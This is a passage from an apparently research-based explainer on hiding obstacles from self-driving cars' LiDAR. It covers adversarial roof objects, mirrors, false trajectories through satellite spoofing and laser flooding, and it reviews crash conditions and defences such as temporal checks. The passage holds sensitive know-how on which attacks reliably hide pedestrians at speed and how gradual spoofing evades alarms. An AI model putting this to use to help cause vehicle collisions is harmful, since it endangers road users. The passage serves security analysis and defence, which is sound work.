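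*LiDAttack* (2024) describes an indoor test with a printed object next to the target. At a nearly fixed distance of just under 7 m, the success rate stayed above 80% only within about 6 degrees on either side. The study counted incorrect identifications as successes, and these are not always missed objects, so even that narrow range may overstate how well the method hides things.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make the hiding effect more consistent by reshaping existing designs so that the recorded points depended less on exactly where the beams landed. They started with 200 designs for each of two detectors, all of which had hidden a car at 15 m in a digital test, and then placed the car and the object in a driving simulator that modelled the sensor. At 15 m in the simulator, 46% of the original designs still hid the car from PointPillars, compared with 84% of the reshaped ones. The next table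 gives the share of reshaped designs that hid the car at each distance.

| Detector | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 52% | 65% | 84% | 41% |
| PointRCNN | 41% | 80% | 80% | 51% |

Moving the sensor back from 15 to 16 m halved the rate for PointPillars. The improvement was greatest near the distance the designs were made for.

The team simulated moving the sensor towards the car with each of five reshaped objects, running Apollo 7.0's version of PointPillars on a frame every 13 cm. From 20 m down to 2 m, the detector missed the car in 82% to 91% of frames, depending on the object. When the sensor approached in the next lane, which kept changing the viewing angle, the detector missed the car in 75% to 89% of frames.

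Three of the objects hid the car in every frame when the run began at 10 m, but in only 85% to 89% of frames when it began at 15 m. If the detector performed the same within 10 m in both runs, it found the car only between 15 and 10 m, in about a third of those frames, and then lost it as the vehicle came closer.

Zhu and colleagues also built objects and tested them outdoors by moving a 16-laser sensor slowly towards a parked car from about 12 m away. At night, PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of frames, but it consistently detected the same car with a harmless object attached. In daylight, with a different car and the object in another position, it missed the car in 80.8% of frames between 12 and 3 m. These are the most direct physical results on how steadily an object hides a car, but they come from two slow approaches. The team attributes the gap between the simulated and physical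 results partly to the sensor's lower resolution and the busier surroundings.

A defender can target the same pattern that helps the sensor record the object consistently. When the researchers smoothed the point cloud before detection, the attack's success rate at 15 m fell from 84% to 22.5%. Smoothing also worsened ordinary detection, especially of cyclists, where average precision dropped from 82 to 63. The researchers did not redesign the objects to resist smoothing, so an attacker who did might regain some of the lost success.

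Ordinary objects, not just specially shaped ones, can hide pedestrians from LiDAR detectors. *OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on simulated pedestrians in three CARLA scenes. The detectors found between 76% and 96% of the unaltered pedestrians, but only 10% to 38% of those with everyday objects added. This was a preliminary experiment, done before the team searched for the most effective combinations. Changing the pedestrian's own shape or reflectivity had a less consistent effect and made little difference to some detectors.

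Li and colleagues found that success varied considerably with distance, but much less with viewing angle and vehicle speed. They also report that pedestrians produced by the full method evaded the detectors in physical tests. Their results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues about distance, but suggest that attacks need not be limited to a narrow range of angles.

### Mirrors that redirect the sensor's pulses

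Most surfaces scatter a laser pulse in many directions, so some of the light comes back to the sensor from almost any angle. A mirror sends nearly all of it in one direction. If the pulse goes into the sky, the sensor records no point. If it reaches another surface and returns by the same route, the sensor treats the bent path as a straight one:

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the surface

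When a mirror reflects a LiDAR pulse, the resulting point appears behind the mirror. Points from the road in front of the mirror can therefore appear where an obstacle actually stands, much as the floor in front of an upright mirror seems to continue behind the glass. An ordinary board would also block the sensor's view of the obstacle, but the board itself would show up as an obstacle.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this outdoors. They put a traffic cone 4 m in front of a stationary vehicle with a 128-laser sensor and placed a mirror between them. They recorded two ten-second runs at each of four mirror angles, about 800 frames in total. The cone's points disappeared at every angle. Autoware keeps a map that marks each patch of ground as free or occupied, and it marked the cone's position as free even though both the cone and the mirror were there.

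Mirrors can therefore remove a real object from LiDAR perception as well as create ghost objects. But when Yahia and colleagues let Autoware drive the vehicle at 8 km/h, they tested only ghosts, and the vehicle stopped for them. Their CARLA simulations also covered only ghosts. They did not test whether the cone would stay hidden as the vehicle approached, or whether the vehicle would drive into it.

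A mirror hides only what is behind it from the sensor's viewpoint, so the hidden region changes as the vehicle moves. In the ghost tests, the mirror's angle determined whether the false points appeared early and persisted or appeared only briefly at close range. Those tests didn't measure hiding, but the same reflection geometry applies, so an obstacle hidden from a stationary vehicle may reappear as the vehicle approaches.

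Pulse fingerprints do not help against these attacks, because the light comes from the sensor's own laser. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mirror ghosts, but its defence does not cover hidden objects.

### Always present, but not always hidden

An attacker using a laser to remove an obstacle has to keep the beam on a moving sensor, and some methods also require precise timing. An object on the roof of the car being hidden requires neither, because it moves with the car and is present in every scan from the moment the car comes into range. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that hides a car by placing drones at calculated positions around it, where the drones must follow the car when it moves. A roadside mirror also needs no synchronisation, although its position relative to the sensor's path matters.

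The detector can still find the car in some frames, even though the object is always present. In the simulated approach from 20 m, the vehicle covered 18 m and the detector found the car in 9% to 18% of frames. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a vehicle covers that distance in about 13 frames, so the same rates would give one or two detections. Even one would give a temporal check an earlier sighting to compare with later frames, but a tracker might need more than one or two to confirm a track.

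Tu and colleagues tested cars over a wider range of distances, but each scan was a separate trial, so their success rates don't show how often the same car would stay hidden from one frame to the next. Attack success also changed with distance in opposite ways for PointRCNN and the density version of PIXOR, so the same kind of attack could fail early in the approach against one detector and late against the other.

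The longest approach that Zhu and colleagues tested began 20 m from the car. Hesai specifies a range of 80 m for dark surfaces, so a vehicle could have detected the car in scans from the preceding 60 m. A test would have to include those scans to show that an object hides a car for the whole approach.

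## How can a false position estimate hide obstacles?

A false estimate of the vehicle's own motion can corrupt a scan after the sensor has measured everything correctly, and the detector may then miss an ordinary car. Laser interference, adversarial objects and mirrors instead change the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor.

### Correcting a scan for the vehicle's motion

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m during a scan that takes a tenth of a second. The sensor measures each distance from wherever it is at that instant, so the last points come from a place 2 m farther along the road than the first. For this reason, Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* requires a timestamp for each point. Motion correction uses the vehicle's pose (its position and orientation) at that time to convert the point to the coordinates of one reference moment, such as the start of the scan:

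corrected point = (pose at reference time)⁻¹ × (pose at measurement time) × measured point

Each pose is a matrix that converts coordinates relative to the vehicle into ground coordinates. Multiplying the point by the second matrix gives its position on the ground, and multiplying that by the inverse of the first gives its position relative to the reference pose.

For a surface straight ahead of a vehicle that isn't turning, the correction adds the distance travelled since the start of the scan to the measured distance. Suppose the vehicle has moved 1 m when the sensor measures the rear of a parked car at 19 m. The corrected distance is 20 m. If the software overestimates the movement by 10 cm, it places the parked car at 20.1 m.

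A position error distorts the point cloud only if it changes during the scan. If satellite positioning is wrong by 3 m the whole time, both poses contain the same 3 m error, which cancels out.

How quickly the error in the position estimate changes determines whether an object appears bent or only shifted. The sensor takes about 25 milliseconds to sweep a quarter of a circle, which may cover the whole side of a lorry in the next lane. If the estimated path drifts sideways by 10 cm in that time, the lorry's straight side appears slanted. If the estimate jumps by 10 cm halfway through, the side appears to have a step in it. The rear of a car 20 m ahead spans only 5.2 degrees, which the sensor crosses in about 1.4 milliseconds. An error that changes gradually hardly changes in that time, so it shifts the car's apparent position without altering its shape much.

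### Making a detector miss cars with a false trajectory

*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an attacker could exploit this step. The attacker leaves the LiDAR readings untouched and corrupts only the trajectory, the sequence of poses used for the correction. The paper proposes doing this through satellite spoofing, in which false satellite signals cause a receiver to compute the wrong position. Unlike an object on one car's roof, a false trajectory can affect every object around the vehicle.

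They tested the idea on recorded drives from nuScenes, whose scans had already been corrected for motion. They divided each scan into 100 sectors, estimated the vehicle's pose for each sector and undid the correction. They then corrected the scan again with a slightly false trajectory, designed to make the detector fail. They limited the position error to 10 cm and the orientation error to roughly half a degree.

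The main target was PointRCNN, whose internals the attacker knew. Without interference, its average precision was 47.4 out of 100 for cars graded easy. The table shows its average precision after each kind of change, along with the effect of random errors of about the same size.

| Part of the trajectory changed | Random error | Designed error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Position, varying smoothly | not tested | 12.5 |
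| Orientation | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Position and orientation | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Random position errors alone caused 85% as large a drop as the designed errors did. The detector therefore seems vulnerable to almost any misalignment between sectors, and careful design adds relatively little. Li and colleagues describe the effect of random noise as a warning in itself. Developers can test for this weakness without simulating an attacker. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the KITTI-C and nuScenes-C benchmarks, which include motion-correction errors among 27 common kinds of corruption.

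Orientation errors do more damage partly because their effect grows with distance. An error of half a degree moves a point 10 m away by about 9 cm, and a point 30 m away by 26 cm. However, the experiment provides little evidence about distant cars, because PointRCNN's average precision for cars between 30 and 50 m away was only 2.2 even before the attack.

In one example scene, the detector missed eight of eleven vehicles. As in the study by Hau and colleagues, though, the fall in average precision also includes boxes that failed the overlap test, here set at 0.7. Moving a perfect box for a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high by 10 cm in all three directions reduces the overlap to about 0.76. That box would still pass, but the same shift could make a box that was already slightly out of place fail. The attack also produced ghost objects, which lower average precision too.

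### Does the attack transfer to another detector?

Li and colleagues also tested the trajectories designed against PointRCNN on PointPillar++, a version of PointPillars with added information about which parts of the scene were visible to the sensor. When both position and orientation were false, average precision fell from 80.0 to 45.0 for cars and from 66.9 to 18.6 for pedestrians. The mean over ten classes fell from 35.4 to 14.8, although the attack was designed only against car detection.

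This test is more informative about missed objects because it matched boxes by the distance between their centres, with limits from 0.5 to 4 m, so moving a box by 10 cm rarely affects whether it matches.

It is less clear that the design itself transferred. Li and colleagues report no random-error baseline for PointPillar++, so the drop may largely reflect a general sensitivity to misaligned sectors. The smooth and unrestricted position errors also gave results within 0.2 points of each other in every class. Since the two patterns are so different, the exact pattern may not matter much for this detector. If so, the attack would be easier, because an attacker would not need to know the detector, but training on imperfectly corrected scans might also remove much of the weakness.

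### Why a smooth error is harder to notice

In the unrestricted version of the attack, each sector can have a different position error, so the estimated path may jump back and forth during a scan in a way that a real vehicle can't. The LiDAR behind the nuScenes recordings takes 0.05 seconds per scan, or half a millisecond per sector. If the position error changed by 1 cm between neighbouring sectors, it would imply an extra speed of 20 m/s, and a simple limit on speed or acceleration would detect the jump.

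Li and colleagues first tried penalising such changes in the false trajectory, but this reduced the average variation only from 0.18 to 0.17 on their scale. They then required the position error to follow a polynomial, a smooth curve over the whole scan. The detector's average precision was 12.5 under this constraint, almost as low as the 11.7 with unrestricted position errors, and the altered point cloud was hard to tell from the original by eye. A defender can't rely on a jump in the path to reveal the attack, because the detector may fail without one.

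Their simulation makes the smooth error look gentler than it would be in practice. The recordings had labels only every half second, so they assumed each scan took that long, ten times its real duration. An error that drifts by 10 cm over half a second adds 0.2 m/s to the estimated speed. The same drift over the real 0.05 seconds adds 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h, which is much easier to notice.

The smoothness also applies only within a scan. Li and colleagues evaluated scans separately and didn't require the error at the end of one scan to match the error at the start of the next. They therefore didn't show that a false trajectory can keep the same car hidden from frame to frame, which it would have to do to avoid the abrupt changes that temporal checks on objects test for.

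Satellite spoofing is known to be harder to detect when the error grows slowly. Many detectors compare the satellite position with an independent estimate of the vehicle's motion and raise an alarm if the difference is large. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises methods that use only the size of this difference, not how fast it is growing or whether the growth is speeding up. A steady drift can stay below the alarm threshold for some time even though, unlike random noise, it always points the same way.

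*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that an attacker can also avoid detection by making the false path agree with the vehicle's real movements and the road network. This may send the vehicle to the wrong place, but it does little to hide obstacles. If the estimated movement during a scan matches the real movement, the correction is right and the point cloud is undistorted, even if the position on the map is wrong. A false path distorts a scan only if it disagrees with the vehicle's real motion, and an independent motion sensor can reveal that disagreement.

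### How much does motion correction rely on satellites?

Several systems make little or no direct use of satellite positioning in this step. Autoware, for example, corrects each point for the vehicle's motion, which it estimates from measured speed and rate of turn. The rate of turn comes from gyroscopes in an inertial measurement unit (IMU). False satellite signals would not affect either input.

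NVIDIA's DriveWorks software is similar. NVIDIA's *Egomotion* documentation describes a module that estimates relative motion from speed, steering angle and, optionally, an IMU, and a separate module that combines the result with satellite data. According to NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the component that assembles LiDAR points uses the first module's motion estimate.

Baidu's Apollo may be more exposed. According to its LiDAR driver instructions, reproduced in daobook's *Velodyne*, motion correction looks up the vehicle's pose and therefore needs the satellite-positioning driver to be running. The troubleshooting advice for an invalid position message is to check the GPS signal. However, the instructions don't show how much a false satellite position would change the pose during one scan.

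Software can also estimate the motion from the LiDAR data. Salem, Giacomini and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing LiDAR performance*, calculate a robot's velocity from the distance measurements alone. *Correcting Motion Distortion for LIDAR HD-Map Localization* (2023) tries different corrections and keeps the one that best aligns the scan with a stored map. Such methods don't depend on satellites, but they would be a poor choice against an attacker who can interfere with the LiDAR itself.

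*An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) notes that a model trained on distorted scans can process them without correction. The study covers models that label individual points, so it doesn't establish how well object detectors would perform on such scans.

### What happens when other sensors disagree?

Systems that do use satellite data usually combine them with other measurements. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, explain how this works in Apollo's localisation, which uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the vehicle's next pose from the IMU and then adjusts the prediction using a satellite or LiDAR position:

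new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. With a gain of 0.1, a 10 cm error in the satellite position moves the estimate by only 1 cm. The filter also compares each measurement with the prediction and can reject one that is too far away. Li and colleagues concede that combined sensors could filter out errors of a metre or more, which is why they studied smaller ones. But they altered the final trajectory directly, so their experiment doesn't show whether a false satellite signal could produce these smaller errors after filtering.

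Shen and colleagues found that this protection usually works but can fail badly. When they searched for the most damaging spoofing possible on a recorded drive, 71% of the results moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm. In a few cases, the deviation grew exponentially to more than 2 m because the filter was unusually uncertain and gave the false satellite positions so much weight that it eventually rejected the other sources. By exploiting such moments, they could shift the estimate far enough for a vehicle to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on six recorded drives.

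Their work concerns steering and lane position, and a large position error does not necessarily hide an obstacle. An error that grew steadily to 2 m over 30 seconds would change by less than 7 mm during a 0.1-second scan. Exponential growth is faster towards the end, but the result shows only that spoofing can defeat the filter, not that it can produce the rapid changes Li and colleagues simulated.

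Those changes would be hard to reconcile with the vehicle's own sensors. According to Ouster's *Lidar Motion Distortion Correction (Motion Compensation)*, an IMU typically takes between 100 and 1,000 readings a second, or 10 to 100 per scan. A 10 cm drift during a scan adds 1 m/s to the estimated velocity, and if it continues for ten scans, the position is wrong by a metre. An attacker could keep the total small by reversing the drift every scan, but moving smoothly 10 cm one way in one scan and back in the next implies a peak acceleration of about five times gravity, which the accelerometers would not register.

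The orientation errors, which did the most damage, conflict with the gyroscope readings in the same way. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which false satellite positions affected the software's correction for gyroscope bias, the small rotation a gyroscope registers even when it is still. A cross-check is therefore more reliable if the satellite data can't influence the inertial estimate used for comparison.

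Li and colleagues designed the false trajectory using the LiDAR scan itself, which an attacker outside the vehicle would not normally have. They argue that an error designed for one scan can be applied to another because the format is the same, but that does not show it would work equally well. They did not demonstrate the attack with a satellite receiver or on a vehicle.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, provide evidence that an inertial cross-check can expose false motion. They studied an attack in which laser interference adds false points, so that the vehicle misjudges its own position when it matches scans with one another. The attack targets localisation and does not hide objects. Their defence compares the motion estimated from LiDAR with dead reckoning, which starts from a known position and adds up the movement measured by inertial sensors and the wheels. It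 combines the disagreement in direction and speed into one number:

disagreement = direction weight × direction error + speed weight × speed error

If the number exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR position and continues by dead reckoning, then restarts LiDAR localisation when the attack ends. In simulations on two validation courses, 96% of the check's alarms were correct, and the check caught 97% of the false motion and prevented large position errors from building up. The group tested the attack indoors with a physical sensor, but reports results for the defence only from simulation.

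Detecting satellite spoofing would require the same comparison, using the satellite-based trajectory instead of the LiDAR-based one. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that good weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. They also aimed to stop abrupt drifts that can put a vehicle metres off course, so their detection rates may not apply to errors of a few centimetres within one scan.

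## Do these attacks work on a moving vehicle, and would it crash?

Whether the vehicle crashes depends largely on when the obstacle disappears and how fast the vehicle is travelling. A vehicle can still stop in time after missing an obstacle for a second, and it can still hit one that it detected in several scans. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors and warns that a successful attack on one component doesn't guarantee harm to the whole system.

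They also say that, to cause a collision, a LiDAR removal attack must hide the object reliably from frame to frame, at close range, while the vehicle is moving, and the vehicle must rely on LiDAR more than on its other sensors. They count an attack as reliable only if it succeeds in at least 90% of frames. That figure is an expert judgement, not a measurement, but it is a rough guide for judging the results below.

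### What each kind of test can show

Researchers have tested hiding attacks on edited datasets, in closed-loop simulation and on physical vehicles. In dataset tests, they alter recorded scans and run a detector on them. The recorded vehicle follows the same path whatever the detector outputs, so these tests can't show whether it would have braked. In closed-loop simulation, the driving software controls a simulated vehicle, so a missed detection changes what the vehicle does next. Physical tests use a real sensor, but in most of them a person drives and the researchers measure only the LiDAR points or the detections.

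The *ATLAS* benchmark is an edited dataset that accounts for some of the difficulty of a real attack. Zhang and colleagues took their removal rates from tests with a real laser, and their simulated attack fails to act on some scans. However, they calculate the attack success rate only from the scans on which it does act. If an attack acted on 80% of scans and hid the car in 90% of those, it would hide the car in only 72% of all scans. The untouched scans matter because a single intact scan largely restored detection in the same benchmark. They leave validation against real spoofing hardware to future work.

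### How late can the obstacle reappear?

A vehicle braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v/a* seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*a*). It avoids a stationary obstacle only if the distance *d* that remains when the obstacle reappears is greater than this:

d > v² / (2a)

Cao and colleagues use this condition in *You Can't See Me* but print the inequality reversed, which would classify a vehicle as safe only when it was too close to stop.

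The formula also leaves out any delay before braking starts. For example, a tracker that needs three consecutive detections to confirm an object delays braking by about 0.3 seconds at ten scans a second. The table gives the distances for braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Braking distance | With a 0.3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 32 km/h | 6.6 m | 9.3 m |
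| 60 km/h | 23.1 m | 28.1 m |

If the obstacle reappears too late, braking still reduces the impact speed to √(v² − 2ad). A vehicle that starts braking from 60 km/h hits an obstacle 20 m away at about 22 km/h, and one 10 m away at about 45 km/h. An attack can therefore cause a serious collision even if it fails in the last few metres, but it may cause none if it fails slightly earlier.

### Apollo at a simulated crossing

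Cao and colleagues connected Apollo to LGSVL, a driving simulator, to test how the software responded to their Physical Removal Attack. The simulated vehicle accelerated from rest to at most 32 km/h towards a stationary car or pedestrian on a crossing. They deleted every point in a sector 5 or 10 degrees wide, and varied the distance from the obstacle at which the deletion began from 50 m down to 10 m.

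Without the attack, Apollo reached its top speed, slowed steadily and stopped more than 10 m short of the obstacle. The attack planned for the last 10 m therefore never began. When the attack started earlier, Apollo accelerated towards its top speed instead of slowing down, and hit the obstacle.

In the simulation, a collision could occur even when the obstacle was inside the affected sector for only 40% of the route time. The obstacle disappeared when Apollo would normally have been braking, so the vehicle was closer and moving faster when the obstacle reappeared. The 40% figure isn't a general threshold, because an obstacle that disappeared only for the first 40% of the route would pose little danger.

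With the 5-degree sector, Apollo detected the pedestrian again, but too late to stop. This is consistent with the geometry, since a pedestrian 0.6 m wide fills 5 degrees at 6.9 m and extends beyond the sector only when closer. The braking distance at 32 km/h is 6.6 m, so a delay of more than a few hundredths of a second leaves too little room to stop.

Cao and colleagues assumed in their simulation that every point in the sector disappeared, so it shows what Apollo's planner does if removal works but doesn't test how well removal works. Their outdoor measurements went no farther than 10 m, while some of the simulated attacks began at 50 m. They also modelled a different sensor from the one they had physically attacked.

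### Removing points from a moving sensor

In a physical test, Cao and colleagues drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead, while a system at the side tracked the LiDAR sensor on the car's roof. The attack removed all the cone's points 83.6% of the time and at least 90% of them 92.7% of the time, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. They attribute the failures to imprecise aim. When a small robot moved towards a pedestrian at 0.1 m/s, the attack removed all the pedestrian's points 85.4% of the time.

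These rates count points, so they don't show how often a detector would have missed the cone. Removing 90% of the points may not hide the cone from every detector. In the indoor test, the cone had about 70 points at 4 m, so about seven would remain. The low speed also makes the result hard to relate to a crash. A vehicle moving at 5 km/h can stop in well under a metre, so it could fail to detect the cone for many seconds and still stop in time if the cone reappeared just before the vehicle reached it. The test mainly shows that an attacker can keep interfering with a sensor as it moves.

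Sato and colleagues tested much higher speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. A person drove a car on a private road past a pedestrian, who stood 2 m to the side of the lane for safety. The driver made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The interference began when the car was up to 110 m away, and the team measured detection over the last 70 m before the pedestrian.

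They used two sensors, each with its own detector. They attacked a Livox sensor with ordinary flooding, and attacked Hesai's AT128, which fingerprints its pulses, with the adaptive version that concentrates on the target. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, flooding | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive flooding |
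|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Livox result is strong evidence that an attack can hide a pedestrian until a car is too close to stop. Between 20 and 40 m, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan without the attack and in almost none with it. The flooding removed at least 97% of the pedestrian's points in that range. A car at 60 km/h needs about 23 m to brake, so it could not have stopped completely in time once the detector began to find the pedestrian more often.

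But the samples are small. At ten scans a second, a car travelling at 60 km/h gets only six scans in each ten-metre band, or 24 over four runs. The 96% figure probably means the detector found the pedestrian in one of those 24 scans.

The attack was no less reliable at higher speeds, although speed had been a serious doubt about earlier work. At distances of 10 to 20 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in 76% to 83% of scans at speeds up to 40 km/h, and in 85% or more at 50 and 60 km/h. A car at 30 km/h needs less than 6 m to brake, so it would have detected the pedestrian in about a fifth of these scans while it still had room to stop. At 60 km/h, detections at this distance would come too late to prevent a collision.

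The AT128 result is much weaker than the attack success rates suggest, because its detector already missed the pedestrian in about half the scans between 10 and 40 m without any attack. At 20 to 30 m, it missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without the attack and 50% of the time with it, so there is no sign that the interference had any effect. In the last 10 m, it missed the pedestrian less often during the attack than without it, which suggests that the baseline is unstable. The comparison is clear only beyond 50 m, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. But a car travelling at 60 km/h still has enough room to stop if the detector finds the pedestrian again at 40 m.

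Sato and colleagues give another reason for the poor results at close range. The adaptive attack has to detect the sensor's own light to time itself, and it sometimes fails to do so. The sensor then records that scan normally, including all the pedestrian's points. Because the hiding is intermittent, a temporal check might be able to detect it. By the 90% standard in the *SoK* survey, ordinary flooding at 60 km/h was reliable down to 20 m, but the adaptive attack was reliable only beyond 40 m.

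### A crash at walking pace

A person drove the vehicle in those high-speed tests, so the detector's output didn't affect the driving. Sato and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which Autoware drove a small development vehicle toward an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Without the flooding attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of the mock car. During the attack, Autoware failed to detect the mock car and the vehicle drove into it.

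The team limited the vehicle's speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. At that speed, a single reliable detection a metre before impact would have left enough room to stop, so the crash required the mock car to stay hidden, or at least to be ignored by the planner, almost until contact. The attack also defeated Autoware's clustering, which had been the hardest of three detectors to fool when Cao and colleagues deleted points from recorded scans.

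Sato and colleagues consider a similar crash at high speed "very likely to be feasible". They reason that the high-speed test showed that the pedestrian stays hidden down to the braking distance, and the low-speed test showed that a vehicle will drive into an object it can't detect. Each half of the argument has good support, but the tests used different equipment and obstacles. The low-speed vehicle used an older Velodyne sensor and a clustering program, and the obstacle was a large car in its lane. The high-speed car used newer sensors and neural detectors, and the obstacle was a person beside the lane. Nobody has yet combined high speed, a newer sensor and software control in one physical test. Both tests also took place on a straight, flat road, where the sensor stays at a constant height and is easier to track.

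There is less evidence for the other ways of hiding an obstacle. Neither the mirror test by Yahia and colleagues nor the physical tests of adversarial objects described earlier showed whether a vehicle would brake, and the attack that relies on a false position estimate has not been tested on a vehicle.

### Would emergency braking help?

Many vehicles have an emergency braking function that can act even if the planner has made a mistake. It can only help, however, if it receives information about the obstacle. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied this in simulation. Their emergency brake calculates the time to collision for the nearest object ahead and brakes when it falls below 1.2 seconds:

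time to collision = distance / closing speed

Ganiuly and colleagues also included adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. Both functions took their input from the tracked list of LiDAR detections. The researchers inserted errors directly into the detector's output instead of reproducing a physical attack.

The most dangerous error was temporarily failing to detect a real vehicle. In highway driving, no error-free runs ended in a collision, but 27.3% of runs did when the software stopped detecting the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The software detected the car again before the crash but treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average, so emergency braking did not make up for even a short gap in detection.

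Hiding attacks can also cause milder errors. When the simulated detector overestimated distances by 20%, as it might if an attack pushed points behind an obstacle, braking started half a second late on average. When detections appeared and disappeared between consecutive frames, the vehicle repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs. An obstacle that reappears in occasional scans may therefore make the vehicle drive erratically without making it stop.

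Ganiuly and colleagues reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% by making the vehicle slow down whenever its detections became unstable, but average travel time rose by 6.8%. Another safeguard required three consecutive detections before emergency braking, which cut false alarms by 63.7%. But the same rule would further delay braking for a real obstacle that has just reappeared.

These rates are useful mainly for comparing conditions, because some of the reported figures conflict. The emergency brake was supposed to act at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, and it did so in 6.1% of the error-free runs. But the shortest time to collision reported for those runs was 1.6 seconds.

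Even with perfect detection, a 1.2-second threshold can't prevent every collision with a stationary obstacle. If the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop in time only from speeds up to about 52 km/h. At 60 km/h, the emergency brake would act 20 m from the obstacle, but the vehicle would need about 23 m to stop. Such a brake depends on the planner or cruise control having already slowed the vehicle, and a hiding attack removes the detection that would trigger that slowing.

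Ganiuly and colleagues tested only temporary disappearance. If an object never enters the tracked list, the emergency brake has no distance to use in calculating time to collision, so it never acts. Slowing down when detections become unstable wouldn't help either, because the tracked list can remain stable without the hidden object. They acknowledge that safeguards at this level can't fully compensate when a real object stays missing for a long time. An emergency brake that uses its own radar or camera instead of the LiDAR detector might still respond.

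### Has anyone done this on a public road?

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously hiding an obstacle from a vehicle's LiDAR on a public road. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because self-driving companies keep most of their sensor recordings private, and investigators might blame a missed obstacle on an ordinary detector failure after a crash unless they checked the raw scans for interference.

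Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their attack on public roads. In their conference slides, they put the equipment cost at just over $12,000 and say the system also takes considerable engineering effort to build. The expense and effort may deter casual misuse, but would matter less to someone trying to damage a robotaxi company's reputation, a motive they suggest in their paper.

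Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies working on automated driving about their findings. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate the impact. The team did not test a commercial vehicle, and they acknowledge that services such as Waymo's robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

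## What do temporal consistency checks test, and what do they catch?

A temporal consistency check relies on the fact that real objects move continuously. Once the software has allowed for the vehicle's own motion, it can work out roughly where an object should be from where it was in earlier frames:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time between frames

At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 m between frames. If it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it is only 4 cm short of where a constant-speed prediction would put it in the next frame. The error grows with the square of the time, so a prediction made a full second ahead could be wrong by 4 m. Over a single frame, though, a real car stays close to its predicted position, and one that appears in the middle of an empty lane is suspicious.

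An attack can contradict the prediction by adding a ghost object where earlier frames predicted nothing, or by suddenly removing a real obstacle's points so that the obstacle is missing from its predicted position. 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, two checks for LiDAR, were designed to find ghosts and were tested only on ghosts.

### Comparing boxes with a forecast

Chengzeng You, Zhongyuan Hau and Soteris Demetriou proposed 3D-TC2 in 2021, which runs a motion model alongside the detector. The model uses about a second of past scans to forecast a bird's-eye map of the road, divided into small square cells, each with a label such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "background". 3D-TC2 then lays the detector's boxes for the current frame over the map. If most of the cells under a box have a different label from the box, it flags the object as a ghost.

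Suppose the detector reports a car 10 m ahead in a lane that has been empty for the past second. The motion model forecasts background there, so the detector's box conflicts with the forecast. If a real car had been approaching that spot, the model would have moved its "vehicle" cells forward to roughly where the box now is. The forecast uses only past scans, so a ghost car in the newest scan can't influence the forecast used to detect it.

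The three researchers tested this on 362 labelled frames from ten nuScenes scenes, about three minutes of driving, using ghosts that lasted for a single frame. The check caught 98.6% of ghost cars with PointPillars as the detector and 98.3% with SECOND, a difference of one frame. It caught only 56.9% of ghost pedestrians with PointPillars and 47.5% with SECOND.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the weakness with small ghosts to the detector's boxes, which may fit an object loosely or enclose nothing real. Small objects also leave less margin for error on the map. With cells 25 cm wide, a car covers about 130 cells and a pedestrian about six. Three or four cells wrongly forecast as "pedestrian" could therefore fill most of a ghost pedestrian's box but would make no difference under a ghost car.

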